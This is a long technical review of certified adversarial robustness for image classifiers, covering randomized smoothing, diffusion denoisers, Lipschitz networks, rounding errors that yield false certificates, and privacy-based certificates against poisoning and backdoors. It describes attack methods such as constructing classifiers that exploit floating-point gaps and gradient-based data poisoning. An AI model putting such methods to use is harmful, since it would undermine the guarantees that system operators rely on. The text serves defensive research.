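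The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much a text has changed. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review alters one word and reverses the verdict. A certificate against every one-word replacement guarantees that the predicted label stays the same after this change, so if the label was correct before, it is now wrong.

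## How much can noise-based defences certify now, and what limits them?

With a large pretrained denoiser, a noise-based defence can certify the correct label for 71 percent of ImageNet images against perturbations with a 2-norm of 0.5, up from 49 percent in 2019. The improvement comes from base classifiers that vote more consistently under noise. The radius formula of Cohen and colleagues has not changed, because no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone. Certified accuracy still falls steeply at larger radii, each certificate takes thousands of network runs, and floating-point rounding errors can make a certificate false.

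### Training against attacks on the smoothed classifier

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy copies of clean images. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Hadi Salman and colleagues attacked each training image before adding the noise. At each step, they altered the image to lower the smoothed classifier's average score for the correct label, which they estimated from a few noisy copies. They then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the altered image. This makes the network's predictions more consistent across noisy copies of each image, which raises p_A and therefore the radius. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49 to 56 percent at a radius of 0.5, and from 12 to 20 percent at 3.0.

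### A denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

Training a large classifier from scratch for each noise level takes a lot of compute. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues instead trained a separate denoiser and put it in front of an existing classifier, which they left unchanged. The certificate applies to the denoiser and classifier together.

Denoised smoothing develops PixelDP's noise autoencoder. It adds the noise to the pixels instead of after the first layer, so the designer doesn't have to limit the sensitivity of any earlier layer. The classifier needs no retraining, but the 2020 denoisers certified only 33 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, well below what Cohen and colleagues had reached by training the classifier itself.

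Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model that other researchers had already trained to generate images. A diffusion model learns to recover an image x from

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and α_t shrinks as the step number t grows. Randomized smoothing produces x plus noise of standard deviation σ. Multiplying this by √α_t gives the form the diffusion model expects, provided that

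σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

For σ = 1, for example, the defence uses the step where α_t = 1/2. It runs the diffusion model once at that step and passes the result to the classifier, whose label counts as one vote. Running the model through its usual many steps generally worked worse, because each step adds new noise and can introduce details that belong to another class.

Diffusion models also make better denoisers because they train on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 and measured an unmodified classifier's accuracy on the denoised images at σ = 0.5. It was 60.1 percent when the denoiser had trained only on that noise level, 68.1 percent with three levels, and 72.3 percent with the full range.

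### Certified accuracy since 2019

The table gives certified accuracy in percent at fixed 2-norm radii, as Carlini and colleagues compiled it. It includes DRT, a 2021 training method for groups of networks that vote together. A dash means they list no figure.

| Method | ImageNet 0.5 | ImageNet 1.5 | ImageNet 3.0 | CIFAR-10 0.25 | CIFAR-10 0.5 | CIFAR-10 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 16.0 | – | – | 22.0 | 2.0 | – |
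| Randomized smoothing (2019) | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.0 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 22.0 |
| With adversarial training (2019) | 56.0 | 37.0 | 20.0 | 67.4 | 57.6 | 38.3 |
| Trained denoiser (2020) | 33.0 | 6.0 | – | 56.0 | 41.0 | 19.0 |
| DRT (2021) | 46.8 | 39.8 | 23.4 | 70.4 | 60.2 | 39.8 |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1 | 38.1 | 13.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 32.1 |
| Diffusion denoiser, tuned classifier (2022) | – | – | – | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |

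The ImageNet system combines a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. Together, the two models have about 37 times as many parameters as Inception-v3. Carlini and colleagues tested their system on 1,000 images, with 10,000 runs per image. Their CIFAR-10 system has 137 million parameters and used 100,000 runs per image.

Both classifiers had trained on extra data, which helps explain the gains. To measure this effect on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues trained a 36-million-parameter network on that dataset alone. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 55.7 percent. Further training on denoised images, similar to PixelDP's retraining of Inception-v3, raised this to 63.8 percent. That is slightly higher than the result for the larger classifier, which had extra data but no such tuning. Extra data is therefore not essential on CIFAR-10, though this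 experiment did not cover ImageNet.

Carlini and colleagues claim the best ImageNet results of any certified defence up to a radius of 2, but their comparison lists slightly higher figures for DRT at 1.5 and 2.0. At 3.0, their defence is 10 points behind. They suspect this is because the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the original when the image is very noisy. The small number of runs probably also contributed. Certifying a radius of 3σ allows at most three votes for other labels in 10,000 runs (0.03 percent), but would allow about 100 in 100,000 runs (0.1 percent).

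Several results from 2024 to 2026 do not fit the table's columns because they use other datasets or norms, or give no radius. In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) removed the denoiser and adapted a large classifier to noisy images by training a small set of added parameters, about a thousandth as many as are trained for a diffusion denoiser. They report over 98 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and over 61 percent on ImageNet, which they call comparable to diffusion denoising. Their summary gives no radius for either figure. A similar classifier reaches 97.9 percent on CIFAR-10 images with no noise added, so the 98 percent figure probably applies at or near a radius of zero.

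Other researchers kept the diffusion denoiser. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers on one. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the denoiser's most damaging errors. This training raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8 to 92.0 percent at a radius of 1.25.

### Certificates from a single run

Lipschitz networks offer an alternative to smoothing. A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change per unit change in its input. If the top label's score exceeds every other label's by at least m, and each of these differences has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation smaller than m/L can change the prediction. For example, m = 0.6 and L = 2 give a certified radius of 0.3. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, notes that this certificate takes only one run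 of the network. It also holds with certainty, apart from rounding errors.

Keeping L small is difficult. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) estimates that multiplying the layer bounds of the deep networks commonly used for smoothing gives a constant between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore restrict the layers from the start, which has usually reduced accuracy on large datasets.

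*LipNeXt* (2026) scaled this approach to networks with a billion parameters. On ImageNet, it reports certified accuracy 8 percent above earlier Lipschitz networks at a 2-norm radius of 1.0, and 3 percent above them at 36/255, or about 0.14. These gains don't show how close the approach has come to smoothing. Headline figures for the two methods are often not comparable, because Lipschitz networks are usually tested at the smaller radius and smoothing at the larger one. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) judged that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but support fewer network designs and often certify smaller radii.

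### The cost of thousands of runs

Larger base classifiers have made each smoothing certificate slower to compute. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on one high-end graphics processor, so 100,000 runs take about two minutes. On ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. A certificate with 10,000 runs therefore takes about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or more than four hours if it is the time for one image. Voráček and Hein needed about nine seconds for 10,000 runs of a ResNet-50 without a denoiser.

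Because of this cost, researchers typically test smoothing on 1 percent of the ImageNet validation images, according to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023). Small differences between published methods may therefore be due to chance.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network near the input. It reports that certification is almost ten times as fast, and that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise is 81.0 percent at a 1-norm radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2 percent for ordinary sampling. But a linear approximation can be wrong at the distances the noise covers, so the result is a guarantee only if the calculation also bounds that error. Such a large improvement also needs independent checking.

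### Accuracy, radius and abstention

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier is 88.6 percent accurate on its own. With smoothing, its accuracy on unaltered images falls to 82.8 percent at σ = 0.25, 77.1 percent at σ = 0.5 and 60.0 percent at σ = 1.0. Only the σ = 1.0 version certifies any images at a radius of 2.0.

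A better denoiser reduces this loss. A diffusion model also handles many noise levels, so the operator can change σ without training another network, as long as every image gets the same noise level. Mangal and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not fundamental, because a classifier can in theory be accurate, robust and easy to certify if images with different labels lie far enough apart. Their argument does not show that training will find such a classifier.

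An attacker can also force PREDICT to abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie. The operator can prevent this by relying on a smaller radius, and the fewer runs PREDICT uses, the smaller that radius must be. With 1,000 runs and an error limit of 0.001, PREDICT abstains only about once in a thousand attempts if the top label's true share is 60 percent. Since Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.25, the label keeps at least this share under any perturbation at least 0.25σ smaller than the certified radius. With only 100 runs, the share has to be about 80 percent for the same abstention rate, and the operator must subtract 0.84σ. At σ = 0.5, the reductions are about 0.13 and 0.42, so using fewer runs at prediction time gives up much of the certified radius.

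### False certificates from rounding

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition. Privacy researchers found the danger first. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that the usual way of generating Laplace noise leaves gaps between the values it can produce. An attacker could use these gaps to breach all four publicly available general-purpose privacy systems with a few queries. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* explains that the last few bits of a noisy number often reveal the original value. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes more attacks of this kind and others based on how long a computation takes.

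Voráček and Hein used the same flaw to build classifiers that receive false certificates. In their simplest example, the input is one number between 0 and 1. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from the noisy input, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the noisy input and 0 otherwise. With exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer, with noise of σ = 0.5, it returned 1 in almost every run when the input before noise was 210/255, but in only 46 percent of runs when it was 0. Standard smoothing certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, although the label changes at 0, which is 0.82 away.

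The problem is worse for images. Smoothing relies on the noisy copies of two similar images having much the same distribution, but rounding can leave them with almost no values in common. Voráček and Hein estimate that many CIFAR-10 images can be altered by at most two brightness steps per pixel value so that a noisy copy of the original has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of being one the altered image could also produce. They built a classifier with 100 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

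Rounding errors seem to have little effect on the certificates of networks that were not designed to exploit them. When Voráček and Hein recalculated the certificates of existing CIFAR-10 networks with a sound method, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. They worry more that a dishonest company could build a network to recognise a known set of test images, as some car makers built engines to detect emissions tests.

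Their remedy rounds every noisy pixel to a whole brightness step. The program uses random integers to draw the rounded values directly from a table of precisely calculated probabilities, which avoids uncontrolled rounding. In theory, rounding is only post-processing of Gaussian noise, so the usual radius formula still applies. Certification takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82 if the operator reuses the same noise for all images, and 31.7 seconds if the program generates new noise for each one. In the one-number example, the sound method correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6.

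Rounding can also affect the computed radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples just inside this radius. They succeeded in up to 21 percent of cases against randomized smoothing on MNIST, although the certificates allowed a failure rate of only 0.1 percent. A method whose guarantees should hold with certainty also wrongly certified about 16 percent of the successful attacks on a small ordinary network.

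These neural-network tests measured the perturbations with ordinary computer arithmetic, which can make them look smaller than they are. For linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues also ran a stricter test using a guaranteed upper limit on the perturbation's size, and the highest success rate on MNIST fell from 23 percent to 0.16 percent. Many of the other violations may therefore also lie at the very edge of the radius, unlike the large errors that Voráček and Hein constructed.

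Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is unreliable because rounding errors grow with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues describe a linear classifier for which a margin of 0.1 is not enough. They recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every step, and reporting the lower limit. This eliminated all successful attacks on their randomly generated linear classifiers.

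### Certified labels can be wrong

As with the one-word change to a film review, a perturbation inside the certified radius may change what an image shows. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports an average certified radius of 2.886 on MNIST, which is large enough for an attacker to turn eight pixels from black to white. Eight well-placed pixels might turn a 3 into an 8, in which case the certificate would guarantee that the classifier still labels the image a 3.

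More noise makes this mistake more likely, because it extends the certificate to larger changes. A designer can reduce the risk by measuring how far apart differently labelled images are before choosing σ. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving users this kind of context, because a radius of 2 could include every other image in one dataset and none in another.

An adversarial example can also have its own certificate. Suppose a classifier labels a clean photograph "cat" with a certified radius of 0.3. An attacker alters the photograph by 1.0, and the classifier labels the result "dog" with a certified radius of 0.4. Both certificates are valid because the attack was larger than either radius. An operator who receives only the altered image sees a certified prediction and no sign that anything is wrong.

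### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues conclude that current certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm, and it does not show whether the input is genuine. They add that certificates can help an attacker by revealing where not to look for adversarial examples, so operators should show certificates only to people they trust.

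Mangal and colleagues defend certification mainly because it ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks, provided the proof and its implementation are correct. They accept that real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound, and that few organisations use certified defences. They consider resistance to small norm-bounded changes a minimum requirement for security-critical systems, because nobody has formally defined when two images mean the same thing.

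The two groups disagree more about whether anything limits the attacker than about the mathematics. An attack smaller than the certified radius of the image that arrives cannot have changed the predicted label. Cullen and colleagues accept this. Their example of a certified adversarial input requires a larger attack, and the size of an attack cannot be determined from the image. The guarantee is therefore useful when another part of the system limits the change, or when an auditor wants to know the minimum accuracy under attacks of a stated size. It is a poor way to detect tampering in images from an unknown source.

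Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. They offer no evidence of how often this happens, and they call for research on how users interpret certificates. They also propose shared, openly checked software modelled on OpenDP, a library of differential privacy tools whose developers review both the code and the proofs. Such a review could catch rounding errors that a correct theorem doesn't rule out.

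## Why is this different from robustness to contaminated training data?

Input-level differential privacy protects a prediction against changes to the image given to a trained classifier. Poisoning changes the data the classifier learned from, and the certificates described so far do not limit its effect. Record-level differential privacy can limit that effect because it treats the training set as the database. The two guarantees are easy to confuse because they use the same inequality.

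| | Input-level privacy | Record-level privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Database | One test input | The training set |
| Neighbours | Two inputs a small distance apart | Two training sets that differ in one record |
| Where the noise enters | The input or an early layer, at every prediction | The training algorithm |
| What stays nearly the same | The distribution of scores for that input | The distribution of trained models |
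| What an attacker may change | The test input, within a certified radius | A few training records, by any amount |

Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that PixelDP applies differential privacy to a model's input, not to its training: "Our learning algorithm is not DP." They add that private training does not necessarily produce a model with PixelDP's guarantee.

The noise that PixelDP adds to images during training is far too weak to hide a whole training record. Two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values typically differ by 0.2 are about 11 apart in the 2-norm. With noise of σ = 0.25, an observer who saw one noisy copy could tell almost without error which of the two images was in the training set. PixelDP adds no noise to the labels, so an attacker who changes a label directly changes what the network learns from.

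### Neither guarantee implies the other

A learner that ignores its training records and always returns the same copy of Inception-v3 satisfies record-level privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, because its output is identical for every training set. For the same reason, nobody can poison it through those records. But the network it returns can still misclassify an image after a small change to the pixels, as it did when it classified a slightly altered panda as a teddy bear.

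A useful private learner can have the same weakness. Record-level privacy limits how much the trained model depends on any one record, but not how much its scores change when someone alters a few pixels of an input.

For the opposite case, take a base classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training record. Suppose inputs are single numbers. One training record lies at 0 and has the label "cat", and 999 records lie at 10 or above and have the label "dog". The test input is 1, and the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1. A noisy copy gets the label "cat" whenever it falls below 5, which happens with probability 0.99997. Randomized smoothing therefore certifies a radius of 4. This radius is exact because the smoothed classifier's prediction changes at 5.

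Now an attacker relabels the record at 0 as "dog". Every noisy copy then gets the label "dog", so changing one record in a thousand has reversed the prediction. The original certificate is still correct, but only for the classifier trained on the original data. The new classifier has a larger certified radius for the wrong label, limited only by the number of runs, so an operator who looked only at the radius would think the classifier had improved.

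Most networks depend less on any single training record than a nearest-neighbour rule does. But a test-time certificate gives no information about that dependence, because it is proved for a network that has already been trained.

### A certificate against poisoning

The PixelDP argument also works for training sets. For a fixed test input, let A(D) be the score that a model trained on dataset D assigns to a given label. This score varies between training runs because the private learner is random. The bound on expected scores uses only the privacy inequality, so it holds for neighbouring training sets as well as neighbouring images.

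Suppose the learner satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy for one changed record and therefore, by group privacy, (kε, 0)-differential privacy for k. If the top two labels have expected scores s_A and s_B, the robustness condition becomes

s_A > e^(2kε) · s_B, or k < ln(s_A/s_B)/(2ε).

With ε = 0.1 and expected scores of 0.9 for the top label and 0.1 for the runner-up, the limit is 10.99 changed records, so the prediction is safe against any change to 10 records. After any such change, the top label's expected score is still at least 0.33 and the runner-up's is at most 0.27. With 11 changed records, these two bounds have just crossed, at about 0.30, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

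As with Laplace noise on pixels, bounding the combined score of all the other labels gives a larger certificate. If all the scores add up to 1, the other labels' combined score starts at 0.1 and stays below one half for up to 16 changed records.

The attacker can replace each of these 16 records with anything, including an image with a false label, but they make up only 0.03 percent of a training set of 50,000 images.

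The certificate applies to the average over training runs, so the operator has to train many models and average their scores. With 10 labels and 300 models, the sampling error on each score is about 0.10, the same as for 300 runs of PixelDP. If the measured averages are 0.9 and 0.1, the operator can only guarantee that the true averages are at least 0.8 and at most 0.2, which shrinks the certificate from 10 records to 6 under PixelDP's condition. Each model also requires a complete training run, whereas a PixelDP run is a single pass through one network. However, the operator can reuse the 300 models for every test input.

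### Limits on what a poisoner can achieve

A guarantee for a single private model is also possible, if it concerns the attacker's average success instead of a fixed label. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved one in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. They contrast their approach, which needs randomness only in training, with test-time defences such as PixelDP, which need random predictions.

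Their attacker knows the whole training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the particular noise drawn. The attacker may alter, add or delete up to k records. A cost function C measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and the attacker tries to minimise its average J over the noise. If C is never negative and the learner satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy, then

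J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data).

The proof integrates the privacy inequality over all cost levels, as Lecuyer and colleagues did for scores. An attacker who wants to divide the cost by τ must therefore change at least (1/ε) ln τ records. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost requires changing at least 7 records, and reducing it to a tenth requires changing at least 24.

Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker who wants to make the model's errors as large as possible can multiply the average loss by at most e^(kε) with k changes. Suppose a single trained model mislabels a certain input with probability 0.1, again at ε = 0.1. Ten changed records can raise that probability to at most 0.27. The operator needs only one model, but doesn't learn whether that model mislabels the input.

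When δ is positive, the guarantee requires the cost to have an upper limit, and it stops being useful once the attacker changes enough records. For example, if the cost lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the bound no longer rules out a cost of zero after 40 changed records. With δ = 0, the cost can never reach zero.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners that add noise to either the training objective or the finished model. Their attack chooses which records to change, then adjusts them by gradient descent. In one test, they attacked a private logistic regression with ε = 0.1, trained on 317 two-dimensional points. When the attacker wanted the model to reproduce a different set of labels, the attacker's average loss, where lower is better for the attacker, was 0.49 after changing 10 points and 0.32 after changing all 317. When the attacker wanted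 specific model parameters instead, the loss was 3.43 with 10 points changed and 1.20 with all 317. Ma and colleagues concluded that changing 10 points was not enough to reduce the loss significantly.

Larger attacks worked on real data. In one experiment, on a dataset of 310 patients, the attack aimed to make the model classify 10 patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. In another, it changed 100 of 1,598 wine records to make the model predict a high rating for one of the worst wines. The wine model had ε = 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the cost stays above e^(−100) times its original value, which offers no practical protection.

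In all these experiments, the attacks did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether the theorem is too pessimistic, because it does not account for how the particular learner works, or the attacks were weaker than the best possible ones. With 100 changed points, the gap narrowed as they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Private training combined with test-time robustness

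In *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020) proposed StoBatch, a method meant to both protect the training records and resist adversarial examples. They point out that adversarial training can make the records harder to protect, because altered copies of private images may reveal that the originals were in the training set.

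StoBatch adds Laplace noise to the training images. It then creates adversarial examples from the noisy images, so the post-processing rule covers these examples too. An autoencoder supplies the first layers of the network, as in PixelDP's ImageNet experiment. To train the autoencoder privately, StoBatch replaces the autoencoder's training objective with a simpler approximation and adds noise to the approximation's coefficients.

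In private training, the privacy loss usually grows with every step, because each new use of a record reveals a little more about it. StoBatch assigns every record to one fixed batch and reuses the same noisy version of the record, so, according to Phan and colleagues, the privacy loss does not accumulate over training steps. Separate machines can also process different batches at the same time, which helps with large networks.

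At test time, the noise in the image and the noise in the hidden layer each provide some robustness, and StoBatch combines them with a composition rule. Phan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and report that it was notably more robust and scalable than earlier private networks.

However, part of the privacy calculation seems to mix up the two kinds of neighbour. StoBatch adds Laplace noise of scale b to each pixel, and the paper states a privacy parameter of 1/b for the noisy images. That is correct for two images at a 1-norm distance of 1, as in PixelDP. But the paper defines neighbouring training sets as differing in a whole record. Its pixel values range from −1 to 1, so two MNIST images can be up to 1,568 apart in the 1-norm. For whole records, this part of the privacy parameter would be up to 1,568 times as large as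 stated.

### Certificates against backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes both the training data and the test input. For example, the attacker might add training images with a small pattern and a false label, then put the same pattern on a test image so that the model predicts that label. Separate certificates for poisoning and for adversarial examples do not automatically cover this combined attack, because the poisoning certificate assumes that the test input is unchanged and the adversarial-example certificate assumes that the training data is unchanged.

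*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* treats the training set and the test input together as one database. Two databases are neighbours if their training sets differ by at most R added or removed records and their test inputs differ by at most a stated amount in 2-norm. Training and prediction are two steps of one private computation, and the certificate comes from their combined privacy guarantee. Earlier joint certificates applied only to particular attacks and to inputs with discrete values.

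For the training step, the framework can use DP-SGD, the standard private version of gradient descent. At each step, DP-SGD does the following:

1. It includes each training record in the batch with a small probability γ.
2. It calculates a gradient for each record in the batch and shortens any that exceed a fixed length.
3. It adds the gradients and Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation is σ times that length, and updates the model.

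At test time, the operator adds Gaussian noise to the image, as in randomized smoothing. The two steps have privacy guarantees of different forms, so no simple formula combines them. The framework represents each step by its privacy profile, which gives the smallest δ that holds for each ε, and combines the profiles numerically with Google's differential privacy library.

Several poisoned records can be in the same batch and shift the total gradient by several times the fixed length. The work reports that an earlier certificate for DP-SGD did not account for this. The work also treats each mix of additions and removals separately. For R = 10, there are 11 cases, from ten removals to ten additions, and the prediction is safe only if it passes the test in all of them. This gives a larger certificate than a single bound covering every mix.

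The CIFAR-10 experiments used σ = 3 and an average batch of 128 out of 50,000 images, so γ is 0.00256. At these settings, one step of DP-SGD behaves much like adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/γ, about 1,170 times the maximum effect of one record. Eight passes over the data take 3,125 steps, which gives μ ≈ √3,125/1,170 ≈ 0.048 for one added or removed record.

This approximation shows how the two attacks share one budget. If p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the total μ must stay below 1.28. If the test image is unchanged, the attacker can add or remove about 26 training records, or replace about 13, since each replacement is a removal and an addition. If the attacker can also perturb the test image by up to one standard deviation of the test noise, that uses μ = 1 and leaves √(1.28² − 1²) ≈ 0.80, enough to add or remove about 16 records. These figures are only illustrative, because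 an actual certificate needs the numerical calculation and bounds on the vote shares.

### Splitting the training data instead of adding noise

The framework also covers Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training set into N separate parts, trains one network on each and takes a vote. If each changed record affects only one part, an attacker who changes R records can control at most R networks.

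In privacy terms, the random step is to pick one of the networks. Changing R records affects the chosen network with probability at most R/N, so the mechanism satisfies (0, R/N)-differential privacy. Adding test noise with privacy profile δ_b(ε) gives a combined profile of

R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

Suppose there are 100 networks, and over all networks and noise draws the top label gets 90 percent of the votes and the runner-up gets 10 percent. If an attacker changes 10 records, in the worst case 10 networks that always voted for the top label now vote for the runner-up. The top label's share among the other 90 networks is then about 89 percent. To remove the label's overall majority, a perturbation of the test image must lower this share to about 56 percent, which requires a 2-norm of at least 1.08σ with Gaussian noise. The same calculation gives the other radii in the table.

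| Changed records | Certified 2-norm radius of the test image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28σ |
| 10 | 1.08σ |
| 20 | 0.83σ |
| 30 | 0.50σ |
| 40 | 0 |

These certificates are larger than those from DP-SGD with the same vote shares. But each network trains on only one hundredth of the data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10, which makes those shares harder to achieve. The method also gives little privacy, because one of the networks may have memorised a particular record.

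### What the joint certificate covers

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared DP-SGD with 100 or more partitions. All networks started from a ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. The certificate treats this starting point as fixed, so it does not cover an attacker who contaminated the ImageNet data.

The work reports better certified accuracy against poisoning than the earlier analysis of DP-SGD. DP-SGD certificates require training many models, which the operator can do before deployment and on several machines at once.

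Many backdoor triggers exceed the limit on the test perturbation. A 3-by-3-pixel white square on a black background has a 2-norm of 3. With p_A = 0.9, certifying against it would require test noise with σ above 2.3, even if the attacker changed no training records.

A poisoning certificate can still help against such a trigger. The operator can certify the prediction on the image as it arrives, trigger included, against changes to R training records. If the attacker changed no more than R records, an ensemble trained on the clean data would then have given this image the same label. The clean data doesn't link the square to a particular label, so a classifier trained on it would often ignore the square. The certificate therefore rules out a backdoor, however large the trigger.

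### Does the noise hide the test input?

The noise in a test-time defence does not keep the input secret, because the operator adds it to the original image. To hide an image from the operator, the sender would have to add the noise before sending it.

Even then, the repeated runs would reveal the image. A PixelDP network built for L = 0.1 uses noise of about σ = 0.25, so a perturbation of size 0.1 has μ = 0.4 in a single run. An observer who sees one noisy copy and guesses whether the image contains the perturbation is wrong about 42 percent of the time. By the composition rule for Gaussian noise, 300 copies have

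μ = 0.4 × √300 ≈ 6.9.

An observer who sees all 300 copies is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. Averaging the copies pixel by pixel would reduce the noise from σ = 0.25 to about 0.014, less than four brightness steps. To keep μ at 0.4 over all 300, each copy would need about 17 times as much noise, or σ ≈ 4.3.

The final scores may reveal much less than this, but they are not private either. Lecuyer and colleagues say that the averaged output "does not satisfy DP", so they don't apply composition rules to the repeated runs. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing uses composition only for the noisy readings within one run.

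Averaging over private training runs also weakens the privacy guarantee for the training records. If each of 300 models satisfies (0.1, 0)-differential privacy, adding their privacy losses gives ε = 30 for all of them together. The poisoning certificate is unaffected because it depends only on the guarantee for one run. But an operator who also promised to protect the people in the training set would have to count the privacy loss from all 300 models. With the DP-SGD settings above, the Gaussian approximation gives a total of μ ≈ 0.83, between the values Dong and colleagues consider reasonably private and borderline.
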